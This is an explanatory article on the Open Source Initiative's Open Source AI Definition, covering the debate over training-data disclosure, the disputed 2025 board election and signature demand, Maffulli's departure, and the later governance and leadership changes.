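The critics and OSI are arguing about two questions. The first is the technical question of what people can learn about a model, or change in it, without its training data. The second is whether a definition of open source AI should include systems whose developers can't lawfully publish their training data. Someone could agree with Barker on the first and Maffulli on the second.

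Developers can change a model a great deal without its training data. According to Maffulli's slides, they have made thousands of versions of Llama with new capabilities, although Meta released neither the training data nor the code that processed it. Maffulli was reporting a complaint from companies that found the OSAID too strict. The complaint is difficult for OSI because, if open source AI only had to be adaptable, releasing the weights would be enough, and OSI would have no reason to demand training code or data information. OSI's case therefore rests on Maffulli's point that studying or rebuilding a model takes more than the weights.

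Without the training data, researchers can still test how a model behaves and examine its weights. But they can't search the data to see whether it contains a passage that the model repeats in an answer, or the questions used to test the model. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), a white paper that the think tank Open Future wrote with OSI, reports that supporters of open data want it for auditing, verifying and replicating models. OSI concedes part of this in its FAQ, calling open data "the best way to enable users to study the system".

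Rebuilding a model is a weaker reason to demand its training data, at least for the largest models. Barker compares the biggest training projects to building a nuclear power station or an aircraft carrier. Few people could afford to rebuild such a model from the data, though searching the data is much cheaper. On the technical question, then, the critics are mostly right about studying a model, while OSI is mostly right about adapting one.

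### Whether to admit models with private data

Maffulli's slides quote the view of the Free Software Foundation, which originated the four freedoms, that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold data such as medical records. The foundation would still call the system nonfree rather than stretch the term, but says that using it could be "ethically excusable".

OSI objects that almost nothing useful would qualify if the definition required open data. Its FAQ says that such a requirement would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla warned against a "gold standard" that no model builder would meet, BigDATAwire reported. Barker also thought that no large language model could meet the stricter rule, but saw no reason for OSI to relax it.

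Whether anyone could meet a requirement for open training data depends on what counts as open. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had already published Dolma, the dataset behind its OLMo models, under a permissive licence, so OLMo would pass if a public dataset were enough. It might not pass if every document had to be free to reuse, because a licence on the collection doesn't settle the rights to each document in it. OSI thought that Dolma had the same legal uncertainties as the Pile.

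A participant in the forum thread about Antiga's objection proposed a compromise along these lines, in which OSI would require developers to use data that anyone can access, whether or not it is openly licensed. Another participant supported this but noted that the compromise would not give people the right to redistribute the data, so Debian could not host the data even in its section for nonfree material.

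Medical models are OSI's most sympathetic example, but they are not typical. Most of the data behind large language models is text from the web, whose authors generally did not agree to its use. Withholding patient scans protects the patients, but withholding web text also protects the developer from the authors, even if it may spare them further copying. The OSAID treats both cases the same way, and makes no distinction for a publisher that simply prefers not to share its data.

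OSI could fix the last of these by adding Maffulli's summary to the definition, along with a limit on contracts that developers sign to avoid disclosure. The definition would then require what Maffulli said it required. This would not satisfy Kühn or Barker, since developers could still withhold scraped text.

### Making more data shareable

Maffulli also tried to increase the supply of data that developers can share. OSI and Open Future held a workshop in Paris on 10 and 11 October 2024, shortly before the release, and published the white paper in January 2025. It recommends "data commons", arrangements in which a community shares data under conditions, such as a duty to give back improvements. Some communities hesitate to publish data without such conditions because they fear large companies will exploit it.

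The paper acknowledges that few data commons have worked in practice, that even fewer have grown large, and that website owners are increasingly blocking AI companies' crawlers. The workshop focused on open and public data, so it had less to offer on the private data at the centre of the dispute.

Maffulli spent much of 2025 on training data. "Datasets are the raw material of artificial intelligence", he said in *Data Governance Conference Tackles AI Transparency*, IDM's announcement of the October conference. In his talk there, he described a "broken social contract" between AI developers and the public, who create the data and then live with the systems. He pointed to two efforts to repair it: a Creative Commons project on signals that creators could attach to their work, and a working group at the IETF, an internet standards body, on a common vocabulary for creators' wishes. Both efforts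 concern permission to train on data, and neither would by itself let a developer republish that data.

### Which models meet the definition

OSI has named only the five systems that passed its volunteers' checks in 2024, including Pythia and OLMo. It says these results "are not certifications of any kind" and that it will not review individual systems, just as it reviews software licences but not the software itself. Developers must therefore judge for themselves whether their data information is detailed enough.

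The checks suggest that this is difficult. In its explanation of draft 0.0.8, OSI said that Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, would fail even under a suitable licence because its makers had not shared data information. But OSI later listed Falcon among the systems that needed only a different licence to pass.

Maffulli acknowledged that few models qualify. His 2025 slides list "None of the top commercial releases fit the Definition" under criticisms that it is too restrictive. At FOSDEM he presented this as a good sign, saying that only models from research institutions and nonprofit groups had passed. He omitted Google's T5, which also passed.

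By September 2025 OSI saw some progress. It said the makers of Granite and DeepSeek R1 were releasing more of their training code, though it did not say that either model qualified. It praised Ai2 for training OLMo "entirely on open datasets", although it had earlier expressed doubts about Dolma. It also welcomed the Common Pile, a new open training dataset from EleutherAI, which had made the Pile.

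Such datasets are the best test of OSI's claim that an open-data rule would limit open source AI to a tiny niche. An earlier one, Common Corpus, contains 500 billion words of public domain text. OSI called it a powerful tool for developing "smaller and more efficient" language models but warned against using it to argue for stronger copyright. If developers can train competitive models on material like this, OSI will find it harder to justify an exemption for scraped text, but the case for exempting medical records would not change.

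Maffulli's slides set out a plan to collect complaints about version 1.0 during 2025 and fix the major problems by the last quarter of 2026. By November 2026 OSI had only just held the first of a series of meetings to discuss the definition's future, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). On 1 December its website still listed version 1.0, with the data rule unchanged.

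## The 2025 board election, Maffulli's departure and what followed

In March 2025, OSI's affiliates and individual members voted on three board seats, which gave members who wanted OSI to withdraw the OSAID a chance to push for it. The votes were advisory, so the board could refuse a seat to an opponent of the OSAID who won, but it had usually followed the results and would have found a refusal hard to explain. The board never faced that choice, because OSI turned one opponent away before voting began and removed two more before it counted the ballots.

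### Two mistakes before the vote

OSI announced the election on 22 January and took nominations until 17 February for one affiliate seat and two individual seats. It corrected the numbers to two affiliate seats and one individual seat on 3 March, two weeks after nominations had closed and four days before it sent out the ballots. FOSS Force's *OSI's Questionable Election Returns Questionable Results* quotes the correction notice.

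Affiliates and individuals vote separately, so candidates had already chosen which seats to run for based on the wrong seat counts. Four affiliates had nominated Bradley Kühn (also spelled Kuhn) for what everyone took to be the only affiliate seat. In *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections* (2025), he recalled telling them that anyone else they nominated would be running against him. Debian, another affiliate, nominated nobody for the same reason. Luke Faraone, a Debian developer who wanted to campaign against the OSAID, tried for an individual seat instead.

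Faraone's nomination arrived about three hours late. OSI had set the deadline at 23:59 UTC, which is mid-afternoon in California, where OSI is legally based, but its website gave only the date. According to Kühn, only one of at least three emails gave the time, and the nomination form kept working after the deadline. Faraone had gone by Pacific time, in which the deadline was still hours away. OSI refused the nomination, saying that an exception would be unfair to the other candidates. According to FOSS Force's *OSI's Roster of Board Election Candidates Doesn't Include Faraone*, OSI had been more flexible in 2023, when it extended voting after Maffulli emailed members the wrong closing date.

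Kühn says that if Debian had known about the second affiliate seat, it would have nominated Faraone a week earlier, well inside the deadline. If he is right, OSI excluded Faraone for a delay that its own error helped cause.

Kühn asked OSI to reopen nominations, even though he thought the error had helped him by giving him two seats to run for and few rivals. He blamed the problems on "innocent human error" and said he did not think the election was rigged. FOSS Force was harsher. It later wrote, wrongly, that OSI had noticed the incorrect seat numbers only after voting ended, but Kühn was already complaining about the correction on 3 March.

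OSI's staff then made matters worse. Kühn had written to contacts at 55 of the roughly 76 affiliates to introduce himself. Less than 12 hours after the ballots went out, the elections team emailed affiliates to say that at least one candidate had been contacting them "without their consent", and called this spam. Kühn says nobody had told candidates they couldn't write to voters.

### The reform platform

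Kühn ran jointly with Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer and former OSI director who was standing for the individual seat. They made four proposals:

- Repeal the OSAID.
- Set up a process for reviewing licences that OSI has already approved.
- Rewrite the board agreement's clause on public support for board decisions.
- Let directors do their work for OSI without using proprietary software.

Under the clause they objected to, directors may disagree while the board is deliberating but must then "support publicly all Board decisions, especially those that do not have unanimous consent". This mattered to the two candidates because a director who had won a seat by promising to repeal the OSAID would have had to support it in public until a majority of the board agreed to drop it.

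Candidates and former directors argued about the clause in the OSI forum thread *What do you think of the Board Agreement?*. Pamela Chestek, then on the board, said that directors could argue as much as they liked before a vote and only had to hold back afterwards. A former director who joined in 2016 remembered a dysfunctional board and credited the agreement with helping to fix it. The former director thought directors should take a disagreement public only rarely, as an escalation. Others compared the clause to "disagree and commit", a management rule at companies such as Intel and Amazon.

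Fontana replied that those companies had written the rule for employees, not for the people who supervise an organisation. He also pointed out that the clause would stop a director from saying publicly that OSI had once approved a licence by mistake. In a later LWN comment, *We all know OSI elections are advisory-only, but the true advice given* (2025), he attributed the problem to the clause's drafting. The wording allows a director to support a decision, in the sense of accepting that the board made it properly, while still saying that it was wrong, but Fontana did not think the current directors read it that way.

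Their main opponents were Carlo Piana, who was running for re-election, and McCoy Smith, a lawyer standing for the individual seat. Piana wrote in *A Vision for OSI's Future* that public contradictions weaken OSI's credibility, and that anyone who couldn't accept the duty of support should step aside. Smith endorsed Piana's platform and wanted to defend the OSAID and mend it if necessary.

### The demand for signatures

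Voting closed on 17 March at 10:00 Pacific time. An hour later, OSI emailed the 11 candidates who were not already directors and told them to sign the board agreement within 47 hours if they wanted the board to consider them. *Signing Board Agreement Merely To Be Considered for a Directorship?* (Kühn, 2025) reproduces the email, which calls the time limit "a hard deadline".

This was new to the candidates. According to Kühn's *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (2025), Fontana had asked about it at an orientation session, and Tracy Hinds, who chaired the board, had confirmed that only winners would need to sign. A member of OSI's elections committee agreed on the forum that OSI should add the signing to the candidates' timeline.

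Fontana asked on the forum why the demand had come only after voting closed. Maffulli replied in the thread *Board Agreement required post-vote for all candidates?* that OSI had heard, while the polls were open, that some candidates might have "no intention to sign the board agreement", which had become mandatory since Fontana last served. He wrote that OSI needed to know who the real candidates were before it ran the count, so the board had asked everyone to confirm that they meant to serve "for process efficiency".

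The voting system partly supports this explanation. Voters rank the candidates, and when a candidate drops out, each ballot passes to the voter's next choice. If a winner then refused the seat, OSI would have to count again without that person. But software does the counting, so a second count would have taken very little effort. Maffulli also confirmed in his answer that OSI had acted on what it heard about particular candidates during the vote. One onlooker in the thread called this "textbook changing the rules during the game".

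Kühn and Fontana both returned signed agreements with changes. Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* reports that they struck out the clause on public support. Fontana described his own change as an addendum. It said directors would "endeavor" to support decisions in public but could dissent on matters central to OSI's mission, such as whether to approve a licence. Dissenting directors would have to make clear that they spoke for themselves and respected the board's process. The addendum also exempted any decision the board made before a director joined. That would have covered the OSAID, so Fontana could have kept campaigning against it as a director.

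A third candidate, Bentley Hensel, signed the unaltered agreement but sent it in late. The organisers of a later petition say that Hensel didn't check email in time.

The board met on 20 March. According to the minutes, Open Source Initiative's *2025-03-20* (2025), Maffulli briefed the directors, who then voted to follow the polls "after excluding the names" of candidates who had not signed in time. Piana left the meeting while the others voted on his seat. The board therefore made the decision to exclude candidates, and Maffulli said it had also requested the signatures. His own role was to brief the directors and defend the decision in public. It is not clear who first suggested collecting signatures before the count.

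### The result and the missing votes

Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) gives the ballot counts but does not name the excluded candidates.

| | Affiliate vote | Individual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 2 | 1 |
| Candidates when voting opened | 5 | 7 |
| Excluded before the count | Kühn | Fontana, Hensel |
| Ballots cast | 48 | 159 |
| Ballots counted as valid | 47 | 148 |
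| Ballots counted as empty | 1 | 11 |
| Appointed | Carlo Piana, Ruth Suehle | McCoy Smith |

OSI removed the excluded candidates' names from the ballots, so some of the 11 empty individual ballots may originally have ranked only Fontana or Hensel. The number of empty ballots is a poor measure of their total support, because other voters may have ranked one of them first and someone else lower.

Hinds told Open Source Watch that the agreement had existed in its current form for five years, and that Kühn and Fontana had made themselves ineligible by refusing to sign it. Thierry Carrez, the vice-chair, said OSI had never had candidates who would not sign. When Kühn accused OSI of tampering with the ballots, Maffulli replied that the document Kühn and Fontana had signed "was not the one the board sent you", or the one everyone else had signed.

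OSI had good reason to require the agreement, since every sitting director had signed it and an organisation can reasonably refuse to negotiate separate terms with each new one. Its case for demanding signatures before the count is much weaker. The board could have counted every vote, published the totals and then declined to appoint anyone who would not sign. That would still have kept Kühn and Fontana off the board, but members would have learned how many of them wanted the OSAID repealed. Hensel, who had a different grievance, was willing to sign but missed a two-day deadline that nobody had announced in advance.

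Ian Kelling, a board member of the Free Software Foundation, and Aaron Wolf, co-founder of the fundraising cooperative Snowdrift.coop, started a petition asking OSI to release the full vote count. FOSS Force's *Petition Attempts to Force OSI to Release Complete Vote Count* (2025) quotes it at length. Sammy Fung, who represents an affiliate, made the same request on OSI's forum. In July 2025 Kühn wrote that OSI was still withholding the results. A forum member argued in *2026 OSI Elections Update* that the procedural slips would not have affected the outcome. That may be true, but nobody outside OSI can check it without the full count.

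OSI published its own review on 21 April 2025. It admitted to "limitations and corner cases" in its procedures and said that future candidates would sign a Candidate Agreement when nominated. It also promised to explain the voting system, which several members had said they didn't understand. OSI called elections "a poor vehicle" for telling the board what supporters thought of its decisions and promised other channels. In the review, OSI did not explain why it had asked for signatures only after the vote, as a critic complained in the thread *Outcomes from the Election Retro*, and it did not mention the full count.

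### Maffulli's departure

OSI announced on 15 September 2025 that Maffulli would leave in October "to expand his work on Open Source AI and data governance". Hinds credited him with building "a strong and resilient foundation". In his farewell post, Maffulli wrote that OSI was a single organisation in a small community of believers, and that people outside that community, whom he wanted to reach, were making the important decisions about AI. He also thought the OSAID "must continue to evolve".

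Three days after the announcement, the board met in Brussels and reviewed Maffulli's performance as outgoing director. According to Open Source Initiative's *2025-09-18* (2025), he gave parting comments and left the room. The directors then passed a motion thanking him for his dedication to the OSAID and for making OSI more professional.

FOSS Force's *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026) reports that "some think" the handling of the election was ultimately behind Maffulli's resignation. It doesn't say who, and the only evidence is the timing, since OSI announced the departure six months after the vote. The board's actions in between are mild evidence against the theory. In April 2025, at its first regular meeting after the election, the board approved the objectives Maffulli had presented for the year and chose him as one of three founders of a new European foundation for OSI. In July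 he was still giving the directors their usual reports on finances and operations. The theory is speculation for now, though these records don't rule it out, because boards don't minute their private discussions.

There is little public record of what Maffulli has done since then. In his farewell post he invited readers to follow his new projects on his website, and an author page at All Things Open still lists OSI as his most recent job. His last substantial public argument on record is the talk on training data he gave at OSI's conference in October 2025, as he was leaving.

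### Bryant and the cancelled election

Deborah Bryant, a former director who had also run OSI's US policy work, took over as interim executive director. The immediate problem was money, because the large one-time grants of the previous year had ended. The board heard this at its October meeting and asked staff and directors to help bring in sponsors. The minutes, Open Source Initiative's *2025-10-17 Board Meeting* (2025), describe staff morale as good, with "some anxiety". By January OSI was still waiting for its next grant from the Sloan Foundation, and the board noted that "our runway is short".

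At the same January meeting, Bryant asked the board not to hold the 2026 election. She gave three reasons, according to Open Source Initiative's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026). First, only one of the three people who used to run the elections still worked for OSI, so mistakes were more likely. Second, a new executive director would soon arrive and would struggle if much of the board changed at once. Third, the elections had never achieved their original purpose, which was to involve large numbers of members and show that the board represented the wider field. The directors approved the cancellation, except for Josh Berkus, who voted against it. They then agreed to set up a working group on governance, with recommendations due by September 2026.

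Bryant was blunter in public, calling the elections "performatively democratic while being gameable and representative of only a small group" in Open Source Initiative's *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026). The group was small, but in 2025 OSI received 48 ballots from about 76 affiliates, a higher turnout than many membership organisations get.

Cancelling the vote also meant that OSI never tested the fix it had promised after the 2025 election. Readers of LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026) were divided. One thought it odd to call elections an "experiment" when Debian had been electing its leader for decades, and said that OSI should have started its review right after the 2025 vote. Kelling, who had led the petition, defended the board on both points, arguing that boards of part-time volunteers should deliberate slowly and that few US charities in the field hold elections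 like OSI's.

Kühn had suggested something similar in his post of 3 March 2025. He wrote that if OSI would not reopen nominations, it should stop holding advisory votes, because they gave members only the illusion of power. He did not object to a board that openly chose its own successors, and he worried that companies could dominate a binding election by buying memberships for their employees. Bryant's proposal largely matched his suggestion but did not address his complaint about the 2025 count.

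Berkus's term ended in March 2026, and the board said it looked forward to working with him in the governance group, which it planned to open to outsiders. The group used the *OSI Governance Survey* (2026) to ask the public how OSI should select its directors. On 2 December it published an update, *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised* (2026). In the summary, OSI says that its board and leadership believe in transparent governance "aligned with our bylaws and the needs of the ecosystem". The bylaws let directors choose their successors, so this statement does not commit OSI to bringing back the vote.

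### O'Brien and the next version of the definition

Duane O'Brien became executive director in April 2026, after running open source work at Indeed, PayPal and Capital One. On his appointment he said that OSI's role was to clarify what open source means at a time when it was "central to conversations about AI, cybersecurity, and global technology policy". FOSS Force predicted that the OSAID would define his time at OSI, and noted that he had given no indication of what he thought of it.

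The board had wanted to revise the definition for some time. In April 2025, a month after the election, it insisted that Maffulli's objectives for the year include a plan for version 2.0. In May Maffulli presented a study based on interviews by Proteus, a research firm, with people who had a stake in the definition. The directors decided that they and Maffulli needed to review the results before acting. When OSI advertised for Maffulli's successor, it listed ["the next version"] of the definition among the initiatives the new director would have to build consensus on.

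That advertisement went out in the autumn of 2025, and OSI continued to promote version 1.0 in the meantime. Its EU policy staff helped publicise the OSAID through a letter in which members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to call out companies that label restricted models open source. In July 2025 the board decided that OSI would keep judging licences for AI models against the OSD, whether or not the models met the OSAID, and promised to explain the difference whenever it approved such a licence.

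OSI began holding the Open Source AI Salons, its meetings on the definition's future, in October 2026, about 18 months after the board had asked for a plan. O'Brien spoke on the state of the organisation at that year's All Things Open, according to Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026). OSI has not set a public date for version 2.0.
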